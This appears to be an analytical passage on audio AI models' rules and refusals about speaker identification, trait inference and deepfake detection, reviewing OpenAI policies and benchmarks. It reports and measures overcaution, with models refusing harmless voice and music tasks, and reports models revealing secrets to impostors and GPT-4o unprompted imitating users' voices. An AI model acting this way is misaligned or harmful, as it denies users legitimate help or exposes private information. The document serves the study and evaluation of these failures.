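OpenAI cites privacy and surveillance as its reasons for the rule, with particular concern for private individuals and "obscure audio of public individuals", which might include a private conversation recorded before the speaker became famous. These reasons are much weaker for a politician's televised speech, but the rule forbids naming the voice there too, even though a blind listener might want to know who is talking. OpenAI doesn't explain why the rule is so broad, but a model can't easily tell a broadcast from a secret recording, and a simple rule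 is easier to train.

The rules on traits depend on whether audio can reveal them. OpenAI uses the term "ungrounded inference" for a guess about something that nobody could determine from the audio alone, such as a speaker's race, occupation, religious beliefs, personality, politics, intelligence, appearance, sexual preference or criminal history. It worries that such guesses could be biased or wrong and could lead to unfair treatment. A listener might plausibly work out other traits, such as accent and nationality, from the audio. GPT-4o may answer questions about these if it hedges, though OpenAI worries about surveillance and worse service for people with certain voices.

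This distinction may not hold as models improve. Rahman and colleagues' classifiers already guessed celebrities' professions correctly about half the time, although OpenAI lists occupation among the traits that audio can't reveal. If a future model could do this reliably for ordinary people, its guesses would no longer be ungrounded, and under OpenAI's wording it would answer with a hedge instead of refusing. But a reliable guess about a stranger's job or income invades their privacy more than a bad one. A rule based on how sensitive a trait is would avoid this problem.

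### What the rules leave out

OpenAI's list doesn't mention comparing two voices or detecting deepfakes. OpenAI calls the list "illustrative, and non-exhaustive", so it may have trained GPT-4o on these requests without disclosing it.

The rule against identifying people by voice arguably covers some comparisons. Suppose a user uploads a labelled clip of a colleague, Anna, and asks whether she is the woman in an anonymous recording. If the model confirms the match, it has named the speaker from her voice. If both clips are anonymous, confirming a match names nobody, so the rule's wording doesn't clearly apply. The concern about surveillance still applies, because linking an anonymous complaint to a podcast by an unnamed host may let someone work out who complained.

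The question "Is this recording fake?" falls outside both the wording of the rule and the reasons for it. If GPT-4o refuses to answer it, the published rules don't explain the refusal. Lin and colleagues suggest some explanations, but the refusal could also be a side effect of training the model to refuse similar requests about voices.

### OpenAI's own voice comparison

OpenAI also had to control which voices GPT-4o could speak in, because a model that generates speech could be used to impersonate people. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o started talking in the user's voice without being asked to.

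OpenAI limited GPT-4o to a few preset voices, which it made with voice actors and used as the correct answers in post-training. It also built a separate classifier that checks the speech as the model produces it and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset.

This check is a form of speaker verification. The reference voice comes from an actor who worked with OpenAI, so consent is less of a problem than when a user uploads a stranger's voice. The check also doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, because it treats any voice other than the chosen preset as wrong. OpenAI was willing to use automated voice comparison as a safeguard for a fixed task that users couldn't redirect at other people.

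In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier detected every meaningful departure from the preset voice. The test material included speech in the other preset voices, clips of GPT-4o copying a voice from the prompt, and a range of human samples. The classifier's alarms were correct 96% of the time in English and 95% in other languages.

In everyday use, the share of correct alarms could be far lower, because GPT-4o rarely slips into the wrong voice. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the test conversations contained a wrong voice. If half of the English ones did, the figures imply that the classifier wrongly stopped about 4% of the normal conversations. If the wrong voice turned up in only one real conversation in 1,000, about 98% of the alarms would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier cuts off more non-English conversations than necessary. But a false alarm only interrupts a chat,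 so a strict threshold makes sense here, even though it would be unacceptable for accusing someone of making a call.

### What OpenAI has published since

In July 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's successors in ChatGPT's voice mode with GPT-Live, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) is much less specific about voices than the GPT-4o card. It lists speaker identification, impersonation and the identification of sensitive traits among the topics that red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, tested in several languages. They first tested a version with no safety training, then did two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards.

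OpenAI reports the results of this work only in general terms. It says that the model complied with its policy on voice cloning and impersonation "by default", and that the early findings led it to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It doesn't say how the model did on speaker identification or what the correct response would have been. For GPT-4o, it had reported that the released model refused 98% of the requests to identify a speaker by voice that it should have refused.

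OpenAI ran new scored tests for GPT-Live, some on recordings from users who had agreed to share them and some on synthetic speech. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) lists the main topics of the synthetic tests as self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, violence and sexual content. OpenAI may reasonably have given these topics priority, because they are serious risks in a voice assistant that people talk to for hours. But good results on these tests are no evidence that GPT-Live still refuses to identify a stranger by voice.

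The rule on output has changed less. GPT-Live speaks in nine predefined voices in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it has safeguards against imitating a real person, but doesn't say whether they include a classifier like GPT-4o's. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers who build their own products with the model have been able to pick from voices in more accents, dialects and languages since September, but they have to apply for a custom voice and show that they are eligible.

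GPT-Live also divides the work differently, handling the conversation itself and passing harder questions to a second model. In ChatGPT, the second model was GPT-5.5 at launch. Outside developers can choose a text model such as GPT-6 Astra or one from another company. OpenAI says that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. This protects users well when they ask about dangerous chemicals, for example, but does little to prevent speaker identification, because a text model never receives the voice. GPT-Live itself would have to recognise the speaker, so any rule against doing so needs to be part of its own training or of the checks on the live conversation.

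Those checks run while the user and the model are talking, and they can steer the reply, interrupt it or end the call. OpenAI has similar checks on GPT-Realtime-2, an earlier voice model for developers. OpenAI says in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) that these checks can halt conversations that break its rules on harmful content, and that its policies forbid using the output for spam or deception. The announcement sets no rule on naming or comparing voices.

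The July card is out of date for some users. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1. That version has run the voice feature for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October 2026 and became available to developers in November, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). The newer card is the better starting point for judging the current model.

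### A detector for OpenAI's own audio

Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has itself offered a limited kind of deepfake detection. Supported audio from GPT-Live now carries a SynthID watermark, a signal that software can detect. OpenAI says in an update to its launch announcement that anyone can check a file for the watermark with its public verification tool, and that developers can build the check into their own products.

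This is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't object to deepfake detection in principle. The update came two days before the AI Act's original deadline for marking generated audio, though OpenAI doesn't mention the law as a reason.

The tool wouldn't help the father with the voicemail much. If it finds a watermark, he can be fairly sure that OpenAI's software produced the speech, but if it doesn't, the voice could still come from another company's generator or an open model on the scammer's own computer. Scammers have good reason to use one of those to clone a particular voice, since GPT-Live has safeguards against imitating real people. The father might easily take "no signal found" to mean that his daughter really made the call.

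### Rules from other developers

Other large developers have also published rules that bear on voices, but many of these cover what customers may do rather than what a model will refuse. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, revised in December 2024, forbids tracking people without their consent and using biometrics without legally required consent. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bars customers from collecting or misusing biometric data without permission. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 closely follows the AI Act, with bans on real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces and on inferring emotions at work or in schools.

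None of these clauses mentions comparing two recordings or checking one for synthetic speech. Google's wording would allow a company to verify a customer who has signed a release, and it would probably allow the father's check, since no law requires him to get consent. It would forbid the stalker's search. A recording doesn't show whether the speaker consented, so Google must either trust customers to follow this rule or find those who don't. A trained refusal requires no information about the user, but it blocks the father's check as well as the stalker's search.

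Microsoft and Amazon applied their restrictions to dedicated products. Microsoft required customers to apply and explain their purpose before using its speaker recognition service, and Amazon's call-centre product had its own consent rule. Both companies could therefore address consent before receiving any audio. Microsoft withdrew its service in September 2025, and Amazon's is also no longer available, so their former customers need another supplier or may try a general-purpose model with no such application process.

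Developers of open models have even less control. Alibaba released Qwen2-Audio under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model for any purpose. Biometric law still applies to a company that fine-tunes it to recognise voices, but Alibaba can't monitor the requests or withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

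## Measuring what models refuse

Outsiders can learn a developer's intentions from a published rule, but they have to test the model to find out what it does. Testing a refusal rule takes two sets of requests, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. With only one set, a model could score 100% by refusing everything or by answering everything, depending on the set.

The two sets should also be similar. If all the requests to refuse are about voices and all the requests to answer are about the weather, a model could pass by refusing any request containing the word "voice". A good test of a rule against naming speakers includes harmless requests that involve a voice, such as transcribing an interview or repeating the name a speaker gives.

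### OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's rule against speaker identification with two such sets, on an early version of the model and on the version it released:

| Correct behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to name a speaker from the voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answer when asked who said a famous line | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Both scores rose, so GPT-4o didn't improve just by refusing more often. But the released version still refused 17% of the requests it should have answered.

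That error could matter a lot, because harmless requests are probably much more common than forbidden ones. Suppose users make 10,000 requests and the model should refuse 100 of them. At the released version's rates, it would correctly refuse 98 and wrongly refuse 1,683 (17%) of the other 9,900, so only about 5.5% of its 1,781 refusals would be correct.

This illustration is a poor forecast because the 0.83 comes from requests that closely resemble the forbidden kind. The user asks who is speaking, and the right answer is a name. GPT-4o would presumably refuse requests to translate a voicemail far less often. If it refused 1% of the harmless requests, it would wrongly refuse 99, about as many as it would correctly refuse.

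OpenAI also doesn't say how many requests it tested. If it tested 100 requests the model should refuse and the model refused 98, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 99%. At 93%, the model would name the speaker in seven of every 100 such cases, rather than two.

OpenAI also does not say what kind of recordings it used for this test. It made many of its other audio tests by turning written prompts into synthetic speech, and it warns that these may not reflect the background noise, overlapping voices and varied intonation of real use. In a separate check with synthetic speech based on 27 varied English voices, it found no difference in refusals between voices.

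For questions about a speaker's traits, OpenAI gives only one combined score, which rose from 0.60 to 0.84. The correct reply was a refusal for some traits and a hedged answer for others. If the two kinds of question were equally common, a score of 0.84 could mean that the model refused every question it should have refused and handled 68% of the others properly, or the reverse. A person worried about profiling would much prefer the first case, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

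### Recognising a refusal

Evaluators also have to decide which replies count as refusals. The easiest way is to search for words such as "sorry", but this would miss refusals such as "It would be better to ask your daughter directly" and wrongly count answers such as "Sorry, the second clip is noisy, but this is the same person."

*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 classification of refusals, separates explicit refusals from implicit ones. In an explicit refusal, such as "I can't help with that", the words reject the request. In an implicit one, the reader has to infer that the model hasn't complied. The classification treats apologies and hedges as separate features that may accompany a refusal.

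A tester can instead have a second language model judge each reply. This handles unusual wording better, but the judge needs a definition of refusal, and researchers don't agree on one. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) does not count replies as refusals if they fail to do the task without openly declining it, and treats them as a different kind of failure. If a user asks whether two clips have the same speaker and the model replies with general remarks about how voices vary, a broader definition could count that as a refusal, but the paper's would not. The same model could therefore have a different refusal rate under each definition.

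*Cannot or Should Not?* also sorts refusals into 16 categories, some for tasks the model can't do and some for tasks it shouldn't do. Classifiers trained on these categories agreed well with human readers. But the classifiers can only sort refusals by what the model wrote, and the stated reason may not be the actual cause of the refusal.

### GPT-4o on 180 audio tasks

The most detailed study of GPT-4o's refusals comes from Lin and colleagues at National Taiwan University, who released it in February 2025. They tested gpt-4o-audio-preview-2024-10-01, a version for developers, on Dynamic-SUPERB Phase 2, a collection of 180 speech, music and other audio tasks contributed by researchers worldwide. They counted refusals once by searching for words such as "sorry" and "apologize", and again by asking LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open text model, whether each reply was a refusal.

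The two counts sometimes differed widely, so the researchers read some of the replies themselves. On speech recognition and lyric translation, LLaMA had mistaken proper answers for refusals. It also read only text, so it could mistake a task that GPT-4o had completed in audio for a refusal. The word search missed refusals on two singing tasks, where GPT-4o sometimes wrote out the lyrics instead of rating or producing the singing. The researchers counted those replies as refusals. Using either method alone would have produced some badly wrong refusal rates.

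GPT-4o refused nearly every request to judge a speaker's age or gender. Dynamic-SUPERB also has two tasks that ask whether clips come from the same speaker, and GPT-4o tended to refuse one ("Speaker Verification") but answer the other ("SUPERB SV"). The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the instructions given with each task, though they also mention audio quality as a possible cause.

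It refused almost completely on three tasks that involved detecting fakes:

| What GPT-4o had to detect | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Machine-generated instrument sounds | 1.57% |
| Altered background scenes | 0% |
| Machine-generated singing | 0% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-4o scored far lower because it rarely answered. If half of its answers on the instrument clips were right, it answered only about 3% of those clips. The scores are therefore almost no evidence of whether it could hear the difference. On a fourth task, listing the edits in a recording, the researchers couldn't extract a usable answer from any of its replies.

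None of these tasks involved a cloned speaking voice. Dynamic-SUPERB puts fake speech in a separate group of tasks and reports that GPT-4o did worse than most of the other models at detecting spoofed or machine-generated voices. The same group includes a task on recognising fraudulent robocalls, which GPT-4o did not refuse. It scored 100% on two sets of calls and 15.79% on a third. The scores of 1.57%, 0% and 0% are therefore not evidence that GPT-4o refuses to check voicemails for cloned voices, because they come from different tasks.

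### Why GPT-4o may have refused

GPT-4o refused to compare two speakers or count the people in a recording, possibly because its training not to name speakers also made it refuse other requests about voices.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found similar evidence in *SEA-SpeechBench*, which tests models on speech in languages used in Southeast Asia, including English and Chinese. For speaker verification, they joined two clips with a short beep and asked whether the speaker was the same. GPT-4o refused 89.5% of these questions and was right every time it answered. They take this as a sign that GPT-4o understood the task but often refused because of a policy against speaker identification.

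That may be right, but GPT-4o could also have answered the easiest pairs, such as a man and a woman, and refused the rest because it was unsure. Its perfect accuracy on the tenth of pairs it answered isn't evidence that it would have done well on the others. When Thebaud and colleagues got a June 2025 version of GPT-4o to score nearly every pair, it made many mistakes.

Another possible explanation for their result is that GPT-4o's refusals depend on the wording of the request or the quality of the audio. They asked for a confidence score and nearly always got one, while Liao and colleagues asked a similar question and mostly got refusals. The recordings also differed, and the model versions may have too, so the wording may not fully explain the difference. The two verification tasks in Dynamic-SUPERB are a better comparison because they were run on the same version of GPT-4o.

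The answer format may also affect how often a model refuses. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose an answer for how far a speaker was from the microphone, it refused about 90% of the time. In a similar task that let it answer freely, it refused much less, and often gave a range, such as 1.5 to 2 metres. They suspect it was avoiding an exact answer it couldn't support.

The third explanation is that GPT-4o refuses tasks it would do badly. The best evidence is that it often refused harmless music tasks, such as saying whether a tune was major or minor, identifying the main note of a percussion recording, or marking the timing of beats. No rule in OpenAI's published list covers any of these tasks. It usually answered when asked to identify the pitch of an instrument, but refused the harder task of writing out a whole sequence of pitches.

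Other models refuse harmless questions too. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models 5,720 questions about speech, music and other sounds. It measured each model's false refusal rate, the share of valid questions the model declined even though the audio contained the answer. Qwen2-Audio refused very often when asked to count words or compare their speed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused often on most kinds of task. When asked which of two instances of a word the speaker had said faster, Qwen2-Audio was right only 3.35% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 1.74%. These scores are as low as GPT-4o's on fake singing and instruments, even though no safety rule would plausibly forbid the question about word speed.

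Still, GPT-4o doesn't consistently avoid tasks it does badly. It estimated the length of recordings, though poorly, and it answered the robocall questions even on the set where it scored 15.79%. On MMAU, a set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions written by experts, it got about 40% wrong but refused only around 1%. It also refused many questions in one musical genre test, although it outperformed the other models on two similar tests.

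The music refusals could come from a different safety rule. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted audio and added filters to block musical output. Asking whether a tune is major or minor doesn't infringe copyright, but a model trained this way might also refuse harmless questions about music, just as training against speaker identification might make it refuse harmless questions about voices.

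GPT-4o's refusals to verify speakers most likely come from a rule applied too widely and unevenly, because the task is so close to one that OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse. This explanation is much weaker for deepfake detection. The near-total refusals there could come from an unpublished rule, but GPT-4o also refused to mark the beats in music, and it's hard to see why OpenAI would forbid that.

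Whatever the cause, training a model to refuse a task doesn't remove its underlying ability to do it.

### Refusals to guess facts about a speaker

The HearSay benchmark, which Wang and colleagues released in January 2026, measures refusals of attribute inference. They gave 13 models 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures, and asked about eight attributes of the speakers. GPT-4o-Audio refused far more often than most of the nine models that they class as open:

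| Attribute | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median of the nine open models | Highest of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 100% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 54.7% |
| Income | 94.2% | 46.3% | 3.1% | 95.5% |
| Education | 65.0% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Gender | 63.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| Accent | 54.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Social stratum | 49.3% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 41.3% |
| Age | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
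| Health | 20.2% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 85.4% |

The typical open model answered almost every question, but MiniCPM-o refused most questions about income and health, and Kimi-Audio refused more than half of those about weight.

GPT-4o-Audio's refusals don't match OpenAI's rules very well. Under those rules, GPT-4o should refuse to guess a speaker's socioeconomic status and give a hedged answer about accent. But GPT-4o-Audio refused questions about accent slightly more often than questions about social stratum. By OpenAI's standard, it refused too many accent questions and too few social stratum questions. Neither problem is visible in its average refusal rate.

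The refusal counts are also doubtful. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller text model, to judge whether a model had refused for reasons of privacy or safety, but they also told it to count "I cannot determine" as a refusal. A model that can't tell someone's weight from their voice would therefore count as protecting their privacy. Weight is hard to judge from a voice, so this could account for some of the 100% refusal rate.

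The judge may also have missed refusals. On gender, it counted 63.4% of GPT-4o-Audio's replies as refusals and 4.3% as correct, which leaves 32% as wrong answers. By that count, the model was right on only about 12% of the questions it answered. Guessing would give about 50%, and most of the other models were right more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o-Audio probably gave many evasive replies that the judge marked as wrong. If so, its true refusal rate on gender is well above 63%.

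It is unclear which OpenAI model these figures describe, because the results name GPT-4o-Audio but an appendix lists GPT-4o-mini-audio among the models used. The health questions used coughs, laughs and other sounds, so a refusal there is weak evidence of how the model responds to speech.

Refusal rates also depend on the instructions a model is given. Wang and colleagues told each model that it was a "Forensic Vocal Profiler" and should judge only the sound of the voice. In another experiment with six models, they replaced this with a request to respect privacy and avoid speculating about personal attributes. The average refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for income and from 7% to 55% for social stratum, but stayed below 1% for gender. A company that builds a product on one of these models can therefore change how often it refuses to judge some attributes without retraining it, and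 a published refusal rate may not hold in a product that uses different instructions.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

HearSay can't measure over-refusal, because it has no matching set of requests that the models ought to answer. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, June 2026) includes both requests to refuse and requests to answer. Each of its harmless clips combines a spoken request that sounds dangerous with background sound that shows it isn't. To take an invented example, someone asking for the fastest way to break a car window sounds like a thief, unless sirens and a rescue crew are audible in the background. The harmful version is the same speech without the background, and the model should refuse it.

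The researchers made 50 background scenes in six categories, including cooking, sport and emergencies, and used AI models to help write ten requests for each scene. That gave 500 clips, and varying the speaker's gender, emotion and speed raised the total to 3,000. They generated the backgrounds with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and the speech with a text-to-speech system.

Several language models checked that each request was harmless in context, and three people then reviewed a sample of 50. The reviewers judged 92% of the sample harmful without the background and 95% harmless with it. A few of the "wrong" refusals may therefore have been reasonable, but not enough to explain the high rates that Yang and colleagues found. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, decided which replies were refusals. Four other models rejudged one system's replies, and each agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 95%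 to 96% of them.

All 12 models refused some harmless requests, from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To compare this with refusals of harmful requests, Yang and colleagues calculate a balanced score:

balanced score = 2 × H × A / (H + A)

Here H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and A is the share of harmless requests that it answers. OpenAI's GPT-Audio refused 42.8% of the harmless requests, so A is 57.2%. Its balanced score was 48.17%, which means that H must be about 42%. The same calculation for five other models gives the right-hand column below:

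| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8% | 83% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 20.2% | 26% |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0% | 90% |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.8% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.2% | 83% |

GPT-Audio refused harmful and harmless requests about equally often. GPT-Audio-Mini refused few harmless requests, but it also answered about three quarters of the harmful ones, which a count of over-refusals alone would miss. Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused the same share of harmful requests, but Gemini refused almost four times as many harmless ones.

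The models refused harmless requests partly because they made poor use of background sounds. When the researchers added a written description of the sounds, every model refused fewer of these requests. Telling GPT-Audio to consider the background and the speaker's likely intent before replying cut its over-refusal rate from 43% to 18%. The researchers report this comparison only for harmless requests, so the model may also have answered more harmful ones. Instructions that stressed safety raised refusal rates, in some cases to 100%.

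AOR-Bench has no requests to compare speakers or detect fakes, and its method would be hard to apply to speaker verification. The method relies on audio that shows a request is harmless, and two voice clips usually don't show whether comparing them is harmless. A test would have to distinguish harmless from harmful requests in the written prompt, so it would measure how far a model trusts the user's explanation.

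### Newer models

No one seems to have publicly rerun Lin and colleagues' tests on a late-2026 voice model such as GPT-Live-1.1. Liao and colleagues published the closest later test of speaker verification in September 2026, but it used GPT-4o. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) includes newer models but mainly reports refusals of openly harmful requests.

Some recent studies test newer models on deepfake detection, but they mainly measure accuracy. In *SEAR*, Wan, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-Audio-1.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite whether speech was genuine. They calculated F1 scores for real and fake speech, then averaged the two. The F1 score for fake speech, for example, combines the share of fake clips a model catches with the share of clips it labels fake that really are. GPT-Audio-1.5 scored 13% to 15%, and Gemini 45% to 52%. They don't report how often either model refused.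 GPT-Audio-1.5's low score could come from refusals, or from calling almost everything genuine in a collection that is mostly fake.

In November 2026, Raza and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 51.7% accuracy across real and voice-converted clips, where guessing would give 50%. If they counted refusals as errors, the model probably answered most of the questions, because refusing most of them would have made its score much lower. Its main problem would then be poor detection, which changing its refusal rules wouldn't fix.

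A new test could do more than update the old rates. It could also help to separate the explanations for refusals, by giving a model easy and hard versions of each task along with harmless tasks for comparison:

| Task | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two speakers | A man and a woman | Two sisters |
| Detect a fake | A robotic voice from an old synthesiser | A clone from a recent generator |
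| Harmless comparison | Speech or music? | Which of two similar notes is higher? |

If a rule against comparing voices causes the refusals, the model should refuse both versions of the first task and answer the harmless questions. If the model avoids tasks it does badly, it should refuse mainly the hard versions, including the one about musical notes. Asking each question in several wordings with the same recordings would show how much the wording affects refusals. The testers would also need to publish the replies so others could check which ones the testers had counted as refusals.

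## Voice assistants that must tell their owner from a stranger

A model that refuses to compare two voices is usually just unhelpful. In a shared voice assistant, the refusal can also expose private information, because the assistant may need to compare voices to keep one person's secret from another.

Suppose a woman tells the assistant in her kitchen, "I'm seeing a divorce lawyer on Tuesday. Keep that between us." That evening a voice asks, "What did I say I was doing on Tuesday?" The speaker may be the woman, who wants a reminder, or her husband. Because both would use the same words, the assistant can tell them apart only by voice.

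### Three ways to handle the question

An assistant that doesn't distinguish between voices will probably read out the appointment to anyone who asks, whether that is the woman who wants the reminder or her husband, who would learn that she may be leaving him. A cascaded assistant works like this by default because its language model receives only the transcribed text.

An assistant that refuses all speaker comparison is no better at identifying who is asking. It can refuse to repeat any secret, which protects the woman from her husband but also keeps her from retrieving her own appointment, or it can answer and expose her just as the first assistant does. It could at least warn her in the morning that it can't tell people apart.

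A third assistant compares the voice it hears in the evening with that of the woman who told it the secret. The comparison doesn't require knowing her name or that the other person is her husband.

| Design | If the woman asks | If her husband asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores voices and answers | She hears the appointment | He hears the appointment |
| Refuses comparison and withholds all secrets | She hears nothing | He hears nothing |
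| Compares voices correctly | She hears the appointment | He hears nothing |
| Compares voices wrongly | She hears nothing | He hears the appointment |

The assistant should require a close voice match before it answers, because a false match could reveal the woman's information to her husband, and that can't be undone. A stricter threshold may cause a false non-match that locks her out, which is annoying, but she can still check her calendar.

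The wording of a refusal can also reveal information. If the assistant says "I can't share that with you", the husband can infer that there is a secret. "You haven't told me about any plans for Tuesday" is true when said to him and reveals nothing. But if the assistant says this to the woman after a false non-match, it is untrue, and she may think the assistant has lost her appointment.

### How well models keep secrets

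Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine audio-language models on this problem in *VoxPrivacy*. They used language models to write fictional secrets and a speech generator to voice the dialogues, which produced 7,107 test items and about 33 hours of audio in English and Chinese. In some dialogues, the first speaker orders the model not to repeat the secret to anyone, including that speaker. In others, the speaker asks to keep the secret "between us", so the model should repeat it only to that speaker. In the hardest ones, the speaker mentions something private, such as worry about a medical scan, and the model has to infer that it should tell nobody else.

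These are the accuracies in English:

| Model | Tell nobody | Tell only the owner | Work out that it is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.9% | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4% | 48.3% | 50.2% |
| Kimi-Audio after training | 88.1% | 83.9% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given text with speaker labels | 97.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% |

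A model that can't use the speaker's voice to decide whether to share a secret will score about 50% in the last two columns, however cautious it is. If it withholds 30% of secrets regardless of who asks, it is right with 30% of strangers and 70% of owners, which averages 50%. All seven open models scored close to 50% before the extra training. Kimi-Audio withheld owner-only secrets from about 73% of strangers, but its precision implies that it also withheld them from about 73% of owners.

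The models could follow the conversations. When one speaker mentioned a harmless fact and another asked about it, the nine models answered correctly at least 86% of the time in English.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.2% on recognising secrets without being told they were secret when it received text with the speakers labelled, compared with 55.5% from audio. So it could usually make the social judgement but had trouble applying it to a voice, although some of the difference could also come from misheard words. These results suggest that Wang and colleagues are wrong to conclude that the main barrier is common sense rather than processing the voice. They base that conclusion on scores falling when a model has to recognise a secret without being told.

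Training helped a lot. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on more than 4,000 hours of similar dialogues, plus recordings for other tasks to preserve its general skills. It then withheld owner-only secrets from 80% of strangers and only about 14% of owners. The training and test dialogues came from the same process, which could inflate the result, but the model also scored 87.7% on owner-only secrets in English dialogues recorded by volunteers.

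The trained model's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 77.5% when the stranger's voice was the one in the researchers' collection most similar to the owner's. This matters at home, where the people most likely to ask about a secret include relatives whose voices may be alike, such as sisters or a mother and daughter. Accuracy also fell, to 79.8%, when the stranger pressured the model with a claim such as "I'm his mother, you can tell me".

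### Newer models on recorded speech

*VoxSafeBench* uses 586 items recorded by 18 people to test the same problem on newer models. It takes the task from *VoxPrivacy*, and the two projects share several researchers, so it is not an independent check. Either the owner of a secret or an impostor asks for it, and the model receives a standard reminder that the right reply may depend on who is speaking.

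Recall here is the share of impostors to whom the model refused to reveal the secret. Precision is the share of its refusals that went to impostors, so low precision means it often refused the owner.

| Model | English precision | English recall | Chinese precision | Chinese recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.2% | 64.4% | 79.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 52.1% | 60.0% | 34.9% |
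| Kimi-Audio | 53.7% | 33.9% | 37.5% | 9.7% |
| MiMo-Audio | 47.5% | 29.0% | 41.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 51.6% | 11.9% | 43.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 52.2% | 8.3% | 46.7% | 9.5% |

If 100 owners and 100 impostors asked for the secret in English, Gemini 3 Pro would withhold it from about 64 impostors and 12 owners. It clearly uses the voice, but it would still reveal the secret to about 36 impostors. If they asked in Chinese, it would reveal the secret to half of the impostors.

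GPT-4o-Audio would withhold the secret from about 12 impostors and 11 owners, so it usually told both and made almost no distinction between them. The same model family refused most of Liao and colleagues' direct questions about whether two clips had the same speaker. The versions may differ, and nothing shows that training the model to refuse such questions caused the leaks, but its tendency to refuse voice comparisons clearly did not keep it from revealing secrets to impostors.

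### The speech grounding gap

A model might leak a secret because it can't tell the voices apart, or because it can but doesn't use the difference. *VoxSafeBench* separates these explanations for several other cues. In one test, a child asks how to use a power drill, and the model should notice the child's voice and suggest getting an adult to help. The testers also ask the model directly whether the voice is a child's or an adult's, and give it the original question as text with "The speaker is a child" added.

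Gemini 3 Pro recognised a child's voice 83% of the time when asked directly, and responded appropriately 85% of the time when the text mentioned the child. When the voice was the only cue, it responded appropriately 39.5% of the time. Qwen3-Omni identified 90% of the children but adjusted its answer for only 0.5% of them. The researchers use the term "speech grounding gap" for a model's failure to act on a cue present only in the audio, even though it can identify that cue and respond well to a written description of it.

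The gap doesn't explain every failure. Kimi-Audio almost never recognised the child's voice even when asked. With angry speakers, Gemini 3 Pro often failed to calm the situation even when the text described the anger, so it may have been unable to choose a suitable response.

The finding does not cover speaker identity, because the direct questions were about age, accent, anger, slurred speech and background sounds, including other people talking. None was about whether the current speaker was the one who had told the secret, so the leaks in the owner-and-impostor test could come from comparing voices poorly, failing to act on the comparison, or both.

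The closest evidence on identity comes from Wang and colleagues, who directly asked eight of the models they tested whether two clips had the same speaker. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 92.2% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 66.1% on secrets that only the owner should hear. GLM-4-Voice, an open model, scored 74.4% on the direct question and 50.0% on the secrets. Qwen2.5-Omni was at chance on both, so it probably couldn't tell the voices apart.

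The first two results look like a speech grounding gap for identity, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence for a gap with children's voices. The direct questions and the secrets used different recordings, and the researchers picked the clips at random, so many of the different-speaker pairs may have been a man and a woman. In a fair test, researchers would ask the model "Is this the person who told you the secret?" about the same dialogues in which it leaks the secret.

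Even if the assistant correctly recognises the woman, reading her appointment aloud in the kitchen will reveal it to her husband if he is within earshot. When asked, GPT-4o-Audio detected other people talking in the background 57.5% of the time, but it warned the user or held back in only 8.3% of sensitive conversations. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 94.3%, but it mostly gave a warning and then answered anyway, so in a small kitchen the husband might still overhear.

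### Whether this kind of comparison is surveillance

Comparing voices within one conversation avoids most of the surveillance objection. The assistant only needs to check whether a voice heard in the evening matches one heard that morning, which doesn't reveal who the speaker is or connect her with recordings elsewhere. Consent is also less of a problem, because the reference voice belongs to the person who asked for protection.

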